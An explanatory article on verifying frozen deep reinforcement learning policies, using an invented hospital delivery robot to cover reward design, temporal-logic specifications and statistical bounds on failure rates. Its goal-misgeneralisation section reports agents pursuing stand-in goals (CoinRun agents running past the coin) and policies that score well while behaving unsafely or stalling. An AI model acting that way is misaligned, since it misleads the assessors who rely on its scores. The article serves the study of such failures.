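# Verifying frozen deep reinforcement learning systems before deployment: what current methods can and cannot show

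## What a frozen policy is and what an assessor must show

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The network controls something, such as a vehicle, a power grid or a simulated aircraft. A scoring rule assigns a number to the result of each decision, and a training algorithm adjusts the network until its decisions bring high scores. The trained network is a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. Developers usually train in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage, and many of them fix the network's weights (the numbers that determine how inputs become outputs) before deployment. A policy whose weights no longer change is called a frozen policy.

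Before a frozen policy is used in a hospital, a car or a cockpit, an assessor must decide whether it is safe enough. The assessor may work for a regulator, a buyer or the developer. Freezing makes the job easier because the policy being tested is the same one that will be deployed, but both regulators and researchers hold that the available methods fall short of what high-stakes uses require.

### States, actions and reward

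Take an invented delivery robot that carries medicines along hospital corridors. A ring of laser sensors measures the distance to the nearest object in each direction, and the robot also receives the bearing and distance of its destination. At every step its policy chooses one of three actions: forward, left or right. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, illustrate their definitions with a robot of much the same kind. Like most of the field, they describe the learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩:

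- S is the set of states. A state fixes where the robot is, which way it faces, and where the people, beds and doors are.
- A is the set of actions, here forward, left and right.
- P gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. A visitor may or may not step aside, so the same action can have several outcomes.
- R is the reward, a number for each pair of state and action. Suppose the robot earns 100 for the step that completes a delivery, −100 for a collision and 0 otherwise.
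- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The robot's sensors do not capture the whole state. For example, they cannot detect a nurse behind a closed door.

One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. In the usual account, which *DreamTest* (2026) follows in presenting a method for generating tests, an episode ends when the system completes its task, fails or runs out of time. The sequence of states and actions along the way is the trajectory. Training aims at a high discounted return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with each one shrunk according to how late it comes:

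G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Maximising this sum can favour a dangerous route. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot has two routes to a ward. The long one takes 60 steps and never leads to a collision, so its return is 100 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55. The short one takes 30 steps and has a return of about 74 when it goes well, but it passes a blind corner at step 15, where a collision would bring the return to about −86. The short route has the higher expected return as long as the chance of a collision is below roughly 12%. If that chance is 10%, a training algorithm that works perfectly will produce a robot that takes the blind corner and hits somebody one time in ten. High return is evidence that training succeeded, but it is weak evidence of safety unless the reward weights collisions as the hospital would.

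The policy is a neural network that takes the distances and bearing as input and outputs a probability for each of the three actions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes the common arrangement, in which the system takes the action with the highest probability. At the start of training, the weights are random and the simulated robot drives into walls. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that preceded a high return more probable. If the robot gives way to a wheelchair, it does so because that behaviour led to high returns in the simulator, not because anyone wrote code for it.

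### What freezing fixes

The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. An assessor can evaluate a specific version of a learned system at design time and then accept that version. A learning system's weights change after testing, so the test results describe a version that is no longer in use. The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify each version of such a system, so any assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. It gave that problem low priority and expected it to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years. For learned systems in highly critical roles, it thought that internationally harmonised methods "might be possible in three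 to five years", or between 2027 and 2029.

A supplier can still replace a frozen policy with a newer one. The hospital's supplier, for example, may record data from the corridors, train further and release a new version every month. Under the FAA's scheme, each version needs its own assurance, and the cost of providing it limits how often the supplier can release updates. The fleet then runs a series of frozen policies, and each approval covers only one of them.

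A frozen policy's behavior depends on more than its weights. Some policies choose actions at random according to the network's probabilities instead of taking the most probable one, so such a robot can turn left and then right on identical sensor readings with every weight unchanged. The FAA's description of learned AI assumes a "fixed and deterministic" algorithm. An assessor should therefore ask for the weights file, the rule that picks the action, and the software that prepares the sensor readings.

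### What freezing leaves open

A change in the hospital can make the robot unreliable even if the robot stays the same. Suppose the hospital replaces a row of wooden doors with glass ones. Laser light passes through glass, so the readings show open space, and a policy that was reliable before drives the robot into a door. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training or testing and those met in use. Approval of the robot therefore applies only to the building as described. The FAA requires the developer of a learned system to consider the range of operating conditions over the product's whole life, and it leaves departures from that range to the existing monitoring of aircraft in service. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards body, states in its *Outline* (2025) for a standard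 on testing AI that evaluation results are time-bound, partly because environments change.

Even in an unchanged building, the policy's actions help to decide which states it meets. Engineers call the policy and its environment together a closed loop, since each action affects the next observation. A robot that keeps to the left of a corridor will meet people coming out of the left-hand doors, which a robot that keeps to the right will seldom do. Marzari and colleagues treat this as central to how policies differ from other neural networks, because a policy has no fixed distribution of inputs from which an assessor could draw a fair sample in advance. This also makes the supplier's monthly updates harder to test. According to *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most testing methods produce test cases tailored to the policy under test, and it is unclear how relevant those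 cases are to any other policy. A new version of the robot may pass the old version's tests because it no longer enters the situations where the old version failed, and it may now fail in different ones.

Policies with memory are harder to assess. Some policies use a recurrent network, which carries an internal record (the hidden state) from one step to the next. Developers choose this design when a single set of readings leaves out something the policy needs, such as the nurse who has just passed behind a door. Such a policy can respond differently to the same readings, depending on what came earlier. If the robot's hidden state carries over from one delivery to the next, the robot may behave differently at the end of a shift than at the start, even though its weights have not changed. An assessor who resets the hidden state before every test run will miss this difference. Memory also makes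 mathematical proofs about a policy much harder.

### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

The assessor's work is called testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST's outline gives each term a separate meaning, though people often confuse them.

Evaluation is the broadest term and covers any documented judgement of whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. The judgement can rest on numbers, expert opinion or both. For example, a hospital might evaluate robots from three suppliers by comparing their speed, their collisions and what nurses think of them. Testing is a strict method of evaluation that uses a repeatable procedure to measure a defined characteristic. An assessor might test the robot by running 1,000 simulated deliveries from a listed set of starting positions and counting the runs in which it touches anything.

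In verification, the assessor checks whether the policy meets the specification that the developers built to. For example, the specification might require that the robot never choose "forward" with an obstacle less than 30 centimetres ahead. In validation, the assessor checks whether the robot meets the needs of its intended use. NIST notes that validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting, while verification does not. A robot could always obey the 30-centimetre rule and still fail validation because the specification doesn't account for the outstretched feet in the ward, which lie below the robot's knee-height sensors.

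Many computer scientists use "verification" more narrowly than NIST does. Marzari and colleagues use it for methods that certify a trained policy's properties by mathematical analysis, some with certainty and some with a stated probability. In NIST's sense, a supplier could verify the robot with test runs alone, so a buyer who takes "verified" on a data sheet to mean "proved" may be getting only a count of successful deliveries. NIST adds that formal verification, meaning proof, is generally out of reach for large models, but the delivery robot's network could be small enough for it, at least for simple properties.

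The definitions are not settled either. In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for designing assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and first asked for comments on how to define and use the four terms. The comment period ended on October 6.

### Who finds the methods inadequate, and why

The FAA's complaint concerns traceability. In conventional aviation software, engineers derive requirements for the aircraft, then for each system, then for each component, and they can trace every piece of the design back through these levels. They can't do this with a learned system. Its lowest-level requirements are the network itself, perhaps thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic, and no engineer can say which weights serve the requirement to give way to people. The FAA concludes that existing guidance for software and complex hardware "is not adequate"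 for learned AI. It sees a similar problem with failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method that lists how each part can fail and what would follow, because a trained network's odd behaviours may not be identifiable beforehand.

The FAA expects its underlying regulations, which require equipment to do its job and failures to stay within acceptable limits, to work for learned AI too, but it lacks an accepted way to show that a network complies. It singles out three applications for study: solving equations quickly, recognising features in images and perceiving the surroundings. None of them is clearly a policy that learned to steer by trial and error, so the gap for deep RL is probably wider than the one the FAA describes.

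A year earlier, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) had given the US Air Force similar advice. It reported that established test procedures "do not translate directly" to AI, and that the Defense Department had no well-established common standard, so each project devised its own. The committee's examples include a deep RL agent that beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Those wins are evidence of skill, but almost no evidence of how often the agent would fly into the ground. The report covers AI in general and is now three years old. The department had already begun to issue testing guides when the report went to press.

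In a July 2026 survey that addresses deep RL directly, Marzari and colleagues call the lack of rigorous behavioural guarantees "a major barrier to deployment" and argue that trial runs alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions. One would expect verification researchers to call for more verification, but people who approach the problem from other directions report similar concerns. Senczyszyn, who works on the approval of trained agents for drone navigation, judges a standard hazard analysis insufficient for RL in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (2025). That analysis maps which parts of a system control which others, but an RL policy, unlike traditional control, runs end to end. *CORE-RL* (2026) offers a certification procedure for policies whose inner workings a vendor keeps secret, and aims to stop those that merely look acceptable on standard metrics.

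Most work on checking neural networks, as Mazouni and colleagues observe, covers single calls to a network, as in image classification. An image classifier is trained by supervised learning, which means it learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. A classifier that mislabels one X-ray in a thousand will make about ten mistakes in a batch of 10,000, and a mistake on one image has no effect on the next. If the test images resemble those met in use, the measured error rate is what the assessor wants.

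If the delivery robot has the same error rate, one bad choice in a thousand, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad choice in a 500-step delivery is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. In practice the errors are not independent, because a wrong turn can leave the robot at an angle to the wall that it rarely met in training, where its next choice is more likely to be wrong too. The robot can also fail without making any single wrong choice. A policy that picks "left" slightly too often might move a centimetre closer to the wall at each step and scrape it after 40 steps from a starting gap of 40 centimetres, even though each choice is defensible on its own. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy that withstands small disturbances at every step can still break a safety requirement over a long run because the errors compound.

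The loop can also reduce collisions. A policy that steers away whenever a wall comes near will correct most of its own small mistakes, so its collision rate may be far below 39%. An assessor cannot convert between an error rate per decision and a failure rate per delivery without knowing how the robot and the corridor affect each other, and therefore has to judge whole trajectories.

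## Turning "safe" into a requirement that can be tested

An assessor needs a specification to judge a whole trajectory. A specification is a requirement precise enough that anyone can tell whether a given trajectory meets it. The delivery robot's supplier already has a reward that scores every episode, but a pass mark for the average return is not an adequate specification, because a policy can meet it and still be unsafe.

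### Why the reward cannot be the requirement

The reward lets a gain in speed offset a loss in safety. At the blind corner, raising the collision penalty from 100 to 10,000 lowers the break-even chance of a collision from about 12% to about 0.2%, or one delivery in 450. But with any finite penalty, the extra speed still outweighs a small enough chance of a collision. A very high penalty can also stop the robot from delivering at all. If every route carries a 1% chance of a collision, the expected loss from collisions is larger than the expected gain from deliveries, so the robot gets the best available return, 0, by turning on the spot until time runs out.

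Rewards also leave out some requirements. *CORE-RL* separates the vendor's reward and safety costs, which the client often can't see, from the client's own. In its example, a telecoms operator buys policies for tilting antennas and setting transmission power from several vendors, each of which may have trained for the easy objectives and neglected the rest. In the hospital, if the reward has no term for fire doors, the robot loses no reward by waiting in front of one. Telling the policy about the missing rule may not help. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that ordinary task feedback can reinforce violations even when an agent has been given the requirements.

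### High scores for the wrong reason

A policy can also earn a high return without doing what the designer meant to reward. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes an agent for the video game Pong that reached the maximum score by inferring the ball's position from the height of the opponent's paddle, which tends to move with the ball. The agent would miss the ball against an opponent that moved differently. An explanation map, which marks the parts of the screen that influenced the action, still gave outside reviewers the impression that the agent was playing as intended. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found a similar reliance on accidental correlations in other game-playing agents, which often failed when the researchers simplified the games.

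*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the classic experiments. Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent keeps its skills outside its training conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The best-known test used CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left, dodges enemies and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin and 0 for anything else. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score on every training level.

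To find out what the agent was heading for, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time it went through and kept moving right. Yet the value estimates of the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, were highest just in front of the wall. An assessor who used the critic to infer the policy's goal would have been wrong.

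A success rate can also hide the fault, so it means little until it is compared with the score of a policy that ignores the goal. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which suggests it had half learned the task. But a script that only moved and jumped to the right, wherever the coin was, collected it in 55.50%. The researchers were promoting their own proprietary method and scored runs differently from Langosco and colleagues, but their two figures can still be compared with each other.

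More varied training helps, but nobody can say in advance how much variety is enough. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then handled coins placed anywhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "distinguishing" if the true goal and a stand-in for it require different behaviour. In two of their three grid-world games, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, while in the third about 1% was enough. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that shortcuts largely disappeared in agents trained by RL to use software tools once the correlation between a superficial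 cue and the task fell below about 80%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that including a few distinguishing levels in training may not stop a policy from learning the stand-in goal. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of distinguishing levels in training. A policy that pursues the stand-in goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training can end with any policy within ε of the best return, and α is no larger than ε, it may end with that one. The theorem shows only that this can happen. The same arithmetic applies to testing. If one test delivery in 200 is distinguishing, a policy with the wrong goal loses at most half a percentage point of its score, which an assessor could easily attribute to chance.

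It is also hard to predict which stand-in a policy will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found instead that shape generally outweighed colour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents retrained on a second goal still favoured features of the first.

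These were toy mazes, with one network design and one training run per agent. If old goals also persist in real products, however, the hospital's assessor needs the robot's whole training history, because a monthly update could leave one in place.

A badly written reward and a misgeneralised goal need different checks. An assessor can find faults in the reward by comparing it with what the hospital wants. That comparison won't reveal a misgeneralised goal, because a policy can learn the wrong goal even from a perfect reward. The error shows only in situations where the intended goal and the policy's stand-in for it lead to different behaviour. Someone then has to judge that behaviour against a requirement written independently of the reward.

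### Three ways to write the robot's requirement

The narrowest form of requirement is a rule on single actions. Under the 30-centimetre rule, for example, the policy must not choose "forward" for any set of readings with a front distance below 0.30 metres. An assessor can check this against the network alone, without a model of the corridor or its visitors. But the rule permits the slow drift into a side wall, because nothing is close ahead of the robot at any step of the drift. It also doesn't require the robot to make progress, so a robot that only turned on the spot would satisfy it.

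Temporal logic can express a requirement on a whole trajectory. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G ("globally") means that a condition holds at every step, and F ("finally") means that it holds at some step, with an optional deadline. The hospital might write:

G(c > 0.10) ∧ F≤500(delivered) ∧ G(wheelchair near → F≤5(path clear))

Here c is the true distance in metres from the robot to the nearest person or object. The formula requires the robot always to stay more than 10 centimetres from everything, to deliver within 500 steps, and to be out of a wheelchair's path within five steps whenever one comes near. Signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities, also gives a margin, which for the first clause is the smallest value of c − 0.10 during the episode. A run whose closest approach was 13 centimetres passes by 3 centimetres, and one whose closest approach was 4 centimetres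 fails by 6, so the assessor can tell a comfortable pass from a narrow one.

Small choices in the formula strongly affect what a test can show. Without a deadline, no finite test run could break the delivery clause, because the robot might still deliver at the next step. The wheelchair clause is true of any episode in which no wheelchair appears, so 1,000 clean runs in corridors without wheelchairs are no evidence that the robot gives way to them. If the supplier computes c from the robot's own sensors, the formula will not account for outstretched feet that the sensors fail to detect. Somebody also has to define "near" and "path clear" in terms a simulator can measure. A visitor who walks backwards into the robot breaks the formula whatever the policy does, so no robot will satisfy it on every trajectory.

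A limit on failure probability allows for this. The hospital could require that, within the operational design domain, the chance that a delivery breaks the formula be at most 1 in 10,000. The operational design domain is the stated conditions under which the system is approved to work, such as certain floors, wooden doors and no more than ten people in a corridor. The approval would then not cover areas with glass doors.

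The failure probability also depends on how often each permitted condition occurs, which a list of conditions doesn't specify. Suppose the robot fails once in 1,000 deliveries during visiting hours and practically never at night. It meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 only if visiting hours account for no more than a tenth of its deliveries. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the US Defense Department, warned that these frequencies are likely to be unknown for autonomous systems. A single limit also treats a bumped trolley and a broken hip alike. Stating the limit per delivery can mislead too, because at 1,000 deliveries a day, 1 in 10,000 means a failure every ten days on average.

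### Counting a useless run as a failure

The delivery clause may look out of place in a safety requirement, but a test that leaves it out can favour a robot that hardly works. *CORE-RL* addresses this with its Unified Reliability Metric (URM). The client defines what counts as reaching the goal, assigns a safety cost to each step and sets a budget d for the total cost of an episode. For an episode τ:

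F(τ) = 1 if the policy misses the goal or the total cost exceeds d, and 0 otherwise

URM = 1 − (the sum of F over all N episodes) / N

Suppose an assessor runs 1,000 simulated deliveries, 300 of them in crowded corridors. Each step within half a metre of a person costs 1, and the budget for each delivery is 10. Robot A finishes every delivery but exceeds the budget in 60. Robot B behaves well in empty corridors, but in crowded ones it passes close to somebody at one step in five, so a full delivery of 100 steps would cost about 20. It stays within budget only because it gets stuck in a doorway after 20 steps, and the simulator ends the run at a cost of about 4. Judged on safety alone, B looks better, because it never exceeds the budget and A does so in 6% of deliveries. But the URM is 0.94 for A and 0.70 for B, because B left 300 deliveries unfinished.

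In *CORE-RL*'s experiments, the metric changes some verdicts. One policy, trained with a penalty on safety costs, steered a simulated robot past hazards to a goal. Over 10,000 episodes, it exceeded the safety budget in 2.0%, which would pass a 5% limit. But it missed the goal in 5.8%, and its unified failure rate was 7.75%, so the procedure rejected it. By these figures, only about seven episodes failed in both ways, and nearly all the runs that missed the goal counted as safe. This would be expected if early endings were hiding risk, but the results don't isolate those endings, so some of the runs may have been harmless failures.

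The verdict also depends on d. *CORE-RL* used a budget of 100 in these tests, while the penalised policies had trained towards a limit of 25. Summing the costs also ignores the order of events and can treat many brief contacts the same as one long one. A client could avoid this by defining a violation with a temporal-logic formula, although *CORE-RL* doesn't do so.

### How rare a failure has to be

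A limit of 5% is useful for comparing policies, but established safety rules are far stricter and set separate limits by severity. In aviation, the US guidance for large aircraft is Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B. For industrial and other electronic control systems, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The limits below are per hour of operation, and the IEC figures are for safety functions in continuous or frequent use.

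| Category | Highest permitted failure rate |
|---|---|
| Aviation, major failure | about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| Aviation, hazardous failure | about 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Aviation, catastrophic failure | about 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 per hour |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million per hour |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million per hour |
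| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million per hour |

For a safety function needed less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, IEC 61508 limits the chance that the function fails when needed. The limit ranges from 1 in 10 at SIL 1 to 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4.

Nobody demonstrates the strictest of these rates by running the finished system and counting failures, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Sparrow and colleagues describe the same difficulty with military systems that contain energetic materials, such as explosives, where the limit on catastrophic failure is typically below 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. They say that establishing such rates by testing is infeasible, so engineers rely on analysis.

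Both regimes rely mainly on the quality of the development process to control design mistakes, including software bugs. The numerical limits apply mainly to random hardware failures. According to the FAA's roadmap, aviation has five design assurance levels that determine how rigorous the development work must be. Each level corresponds to a class of hazard, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The agency suggests starting with AI functions whose failure would be minor and moving to more critical ones as experience grows.

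### Requirements that stop at the network

That process depends on tracing requirements, which is difficult with learned policies. Suppose an engineer writes the delivery robot's controller by hand. "Do not injure patients" leads to "give way to people", which leads to "do not move forward with an obstacle within 30 centimetres", which leads to a particular line of code. A reviewer can follow the chain down to check that every requirement is implemented, and up to find code that serves no requirement, such as a routine that sends the robot to the end of every corridor.

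The last step in the chain of requirements fails for a trained policy. According to the FAA, the designer can't derive requirements that directly describe the network, or validate them by showing that they cover the level above. The network itself takes the place of the lowest-level requirements. Engineers can still use conventional methods to check that the chip and software carry out the network's arithmetic correctly, but this only shows that the robot runs the policy it was given, even if that policy has learned to go right instead of to reach the coin.

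Without tracing, developers lose one of the main ways to catch functions that nobody asked for, such as a misgeneralised goal. The FAA suggests that extensive stress testing of the AI component, with further tests of the system and the whole aircraft, may partly compensate. It also suggests that new assurance methods may include criteria for choosing formal methods. A proof that the whole network obeys the 30-centimetre rule would connect that requirement to the policy, even though nobody could assign the rule to particular weights. The proof would not rule out unwanted behaviour that the rule doesn't cover.

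### What better specification methods would have to supply

An assessor can already write precise requirements for known hazards. Identifying unknown hazards is harder, and writing a formula will not reveal that a rule about fire doors is missing. Better methods would have to gather such rules from incident records and the people who work in the building, then check the resulting formula against trajectories those people have already judged safe or unsafe.

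They would also have to produce the situations that separate a goal from its stand-ins, without knowing the stand-ins beforehand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a training method that may help, in which an automated adversary selects the levels where the policy's return falls furthest below the best achievable. The strongest version was highly robust in all three games whenever training included any levels that separated the goal from a stand-in, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best return. A version that estimated the best return from past runs did worse than standard training in one game. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

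The hardest step is dividing the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000 into smaller claims about how the policy behaves at blind corners, in doorways and near wheelchairs. An assessor would have to be able to test or prove each claim, and a sound argument would have to show that if all the claims hold, the total probability of failure stays below the limit. Without that argument, the assessor has to measure the failure probability of the complete closed loop.

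## How many test runs are enough

The simplest way to measure the delivery robot's failure probability is to run it many times and count the deliveries that break the specification. Suppose an assessor runs 1,000 deliveries and none fails. The failure probability could still be 1 in 2,000, because a robot with that rate completes 1,000 deliveries without a failure about 61% of the time. A run of deliveries without a failure can rule out only failure rates high enough to have made that result unlikely.

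### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the failure probability per episode. If the episodes are independent, the chance that N of them in a row are clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. The assessor chooses a small number δ (delta), the acceptable risk of being misled, and finds the p at which that chance equals δ:

(1 − p)ᴺ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/N)

If N test runs produce no failures, the assessor can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is at most 1 − δ^(1/N). If the failure probability were any higher, N runs without a failure would occur less than δ of the time. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bound is close to 3/N.

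| Limit to demonstrate | Clean testing needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per delivery | about 3,000 deliveries |
| 1 in 10,000 per delivery | about 30,000 deliveries |
| 1 in 1 million per delivery | about 3 million deliveries |
| 1 in 1 billion per hour | about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years |

A simulator can easily run enough deliveries to test the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000. If each simulated delivery takes one second to compute, a single processor finishes 30,000 in just over eight hours.

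The 95% confidence level means that a robot that breaks the limit will pass less than 5% of the time, not that this robot has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. The 5% figure holds only if the supplier gets one attempt. If the supplier submits a new version every month, and each has a failure probability just above the limit, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 versions passes is about 46%. An assessor should fix the number of runs in advance and keep a record of every failed attempt.

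The test can also reject robots that meet the requirement. A robot that fails once in 20,000 deliveries is twice as reliable as the hospital requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it could fail no more than about once in 285,000 deliveries, a failure rate about 28 times lower than the hospital's limit.

Test runs in a simulator can easily fail to be independent. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, the same starting position always leads to the same trajectory, so running 100 starting positions 300 times each gives 100 independent results rather than 30,000. The assessor has to randomly sample new conditions for each delivery, with visitors, beds and sensor errors occurring as often as they do in the hospital.

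### When some runs fail

A test that allows a few failures is fairer to good robots. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the formula to k failures in N episodes. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N episodes fail. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the earlier one. The bound holds for any number of episodes, unlike the textbook method of adding a multiple of the standard error to the observed failure rate. If no episodes fail, the textbook method gives an upper bound of zero.

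*CORE-RL*, the certification procedure that supplied the Unified Reliability Metric, uses the Clopper–Pearson bound and lists how many episodes it takes to certify a 5% limit at 90% confidence:

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The closer a policy's true rate is to the limit, the more episodes the assessor needs to tell which side it is on.

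*CORE-RL* suggests using these figures adaptively, by adding episodes as long as a pass still looks possible, but the bound no longer holds under that procedure. A policy with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 10% chance of completing 45 episodes without a failure, as intended. But if the assessor responds to a single failure by continuing to 77 episodes, the total chance of a pass rises to about 14.5%, and allowing a further extension to 105 raises it to nearly 18%. Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data by setting a stricter threshold at each look.

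For an average, such as the mean return or the mean safety cost, the corresponding tool is Hoeffding's bound. If every episode's return lies between a and b, then with confidence 1 − δ:

true mean ≥ observed mean − (b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

The bound makes no assumption about how returns are distributed within their range, so it is very loose when the range is wide. In *CORE-RL*'s tests, a simulated car had a mean return of 23.35 over 10,000 episodes, but the bound guaranteed only that the true mean was above −276.64. The gap of 300 between the measured mean and the bound implies an assumed range of about 20,000. Because the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, narrowing it to 1 would take 900 million episodes. For a simulated walking robot with a mean return of 2,863, the same gap still gave a useful guarantee that the true mean was above 2,563.

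### Certifying a range of conditions

A single count applies to a single set of conditions. *CORE-RL* tries to map the conditions in which a policy remains reliable, without any access to its weights. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The client runs the policy without added noise and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound on its unified failure rate, which counts both missed goals and excessive safety costs. If the bound is above 5%, the policy fails.
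2. The client then adds noise to what the policy observes, to the actions it sends, or to both. The noise levels form a grid, for example 0, 5% and 10% of each quantity's range, which gives nine cells.
3. The client runs 10,000 fresh episodes in each cell and computes the bounds again.
4. The cells where the failure bound is at most 5% make up the accepted region, which *CORE-RL* calls the safe operational design domain.

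The experiments used three robots. A four-legged walker had to stay under a speed limit, while a car and a simpler "point" robot had to reach goals past hazards. For each robot, the team trained four policies, using two standard deep RL algorithms (PPO and TRPO), each with and without a penalty on safety costs. Only two of the 12 policies passed when tested without noise, both trained using TRPO with the penalty. The table gives that method's observed failure rates for each robot under random Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise.

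| Added noise | Walker | Car | Point robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| 5% on actions | 13.1% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| 10% on actions | 36.0% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| 5% on observations | 92.0% | 74.1% | 38.9% |

All three policies fail badly with 5% noise on their observations, but the grid has no values between 0 and 5%. If the delivery robot's lasers had a range of 10 metres, 5% noise would mean errors of around half a metre. The hospital would want to know what happens with errors of two or three centimetres, but a bound for one cell doesn't apply to conditions between cells.

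Oddly, the car policy failed without noise, because its bound was 5.10%, but passed with 5% or 10% noise on its actions. The observed rates differ by no more than a quarter of a percentage point, which is about what chance produces in samples of 10,000, so luck largely determines the edge of the accepted region. Similarly, the policy failed in all three cells without a delay but passed in every cell with a delay of two or five steps. *CORE-RL*'s discussion nevertheless calls it unreliable under delays.

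Another test used bounded adversarial disturbances, meant to represent an attacker who can alter what the policy observes or does by up to 6%. The point robot passed in all nine cells, the walker in seven and the car in two. The point robot's failure rate stayed near 3% under attack but reached 39% under random noise. An attack should do more damage than random noise of a similar size, so either the two scales aren't comparable or the attack was weak. In either case, these passes are poor evidence of resistance to a capable attacker.

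Changing the course layout raised the penalised policy's failure rate more than changing the car's mechanics did. The rate stayed between 4.6% and 5.3% when the team changed the car's mass and friction by up to a quarter, but rose to 18.9% with a "mild" change of layout and 15.8% with a "hard" one. The layout result is more worrying for a hospital that moves its furniture. The experiments also used only one training run per method and robot, so they can't show whether another policy trained the same way would have the same accepted region.

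### Many cells, many chances of a lucky pass

The more cells an assessor tests, the more likely the policy is to pass some of them by luck. Suppose the true failure rate is just over 5% in each of 100 cells, and the assessor tests each cell at 90% confidence for a failure rate below 5%. Each cell has about a 10% chance of passing, so the assessor will falsely certify about ten.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of cells. With δ = 0.1 and 100 cells, each cell gets δ = 0.001, and the chance of at least one false certificate across the grid is at most 10%. At a 5% limit, the number of clean runs needed per cell only triples, from 45 to 135, because it grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

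*CORE-RL* applies this correction, and in one case it changes the verdict. The car's rate of 4.60% without noise gives an uncorrected bound of about 4.9%, which would pass, but the corrected bound is 5.10%, which fails. However, the correction covers only the 9, 12 or 15 cells of one policy under one kind of disturbance. Each car policy faced seven kinds, or 75 cells in all, and each kind carries its own 10% risk of a false certificate. In the worst case, the chance of at least one false certificate for a policy would be about a half. Correcting for all 75 cells would raise the bound for the car with 5% action noise from 4.93% to about 5.1%, changing that pass to a fail. The planning figure of 45 runs is also uncorrected, and with the correction a nine-cell grid needs 88 runs per cell.

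None of this comes close to meeting the hospital's limit. With 10,000 episodes in a nine-cell grid, the corrected bound is about 4 in 10,000 even if there are no failures. To certify 1 in 10,000 across 100 cells at 95% confidence for the whole grid, the assessor would need about 76,000 failure-free deliveries per cell, or 7.6 million in total.

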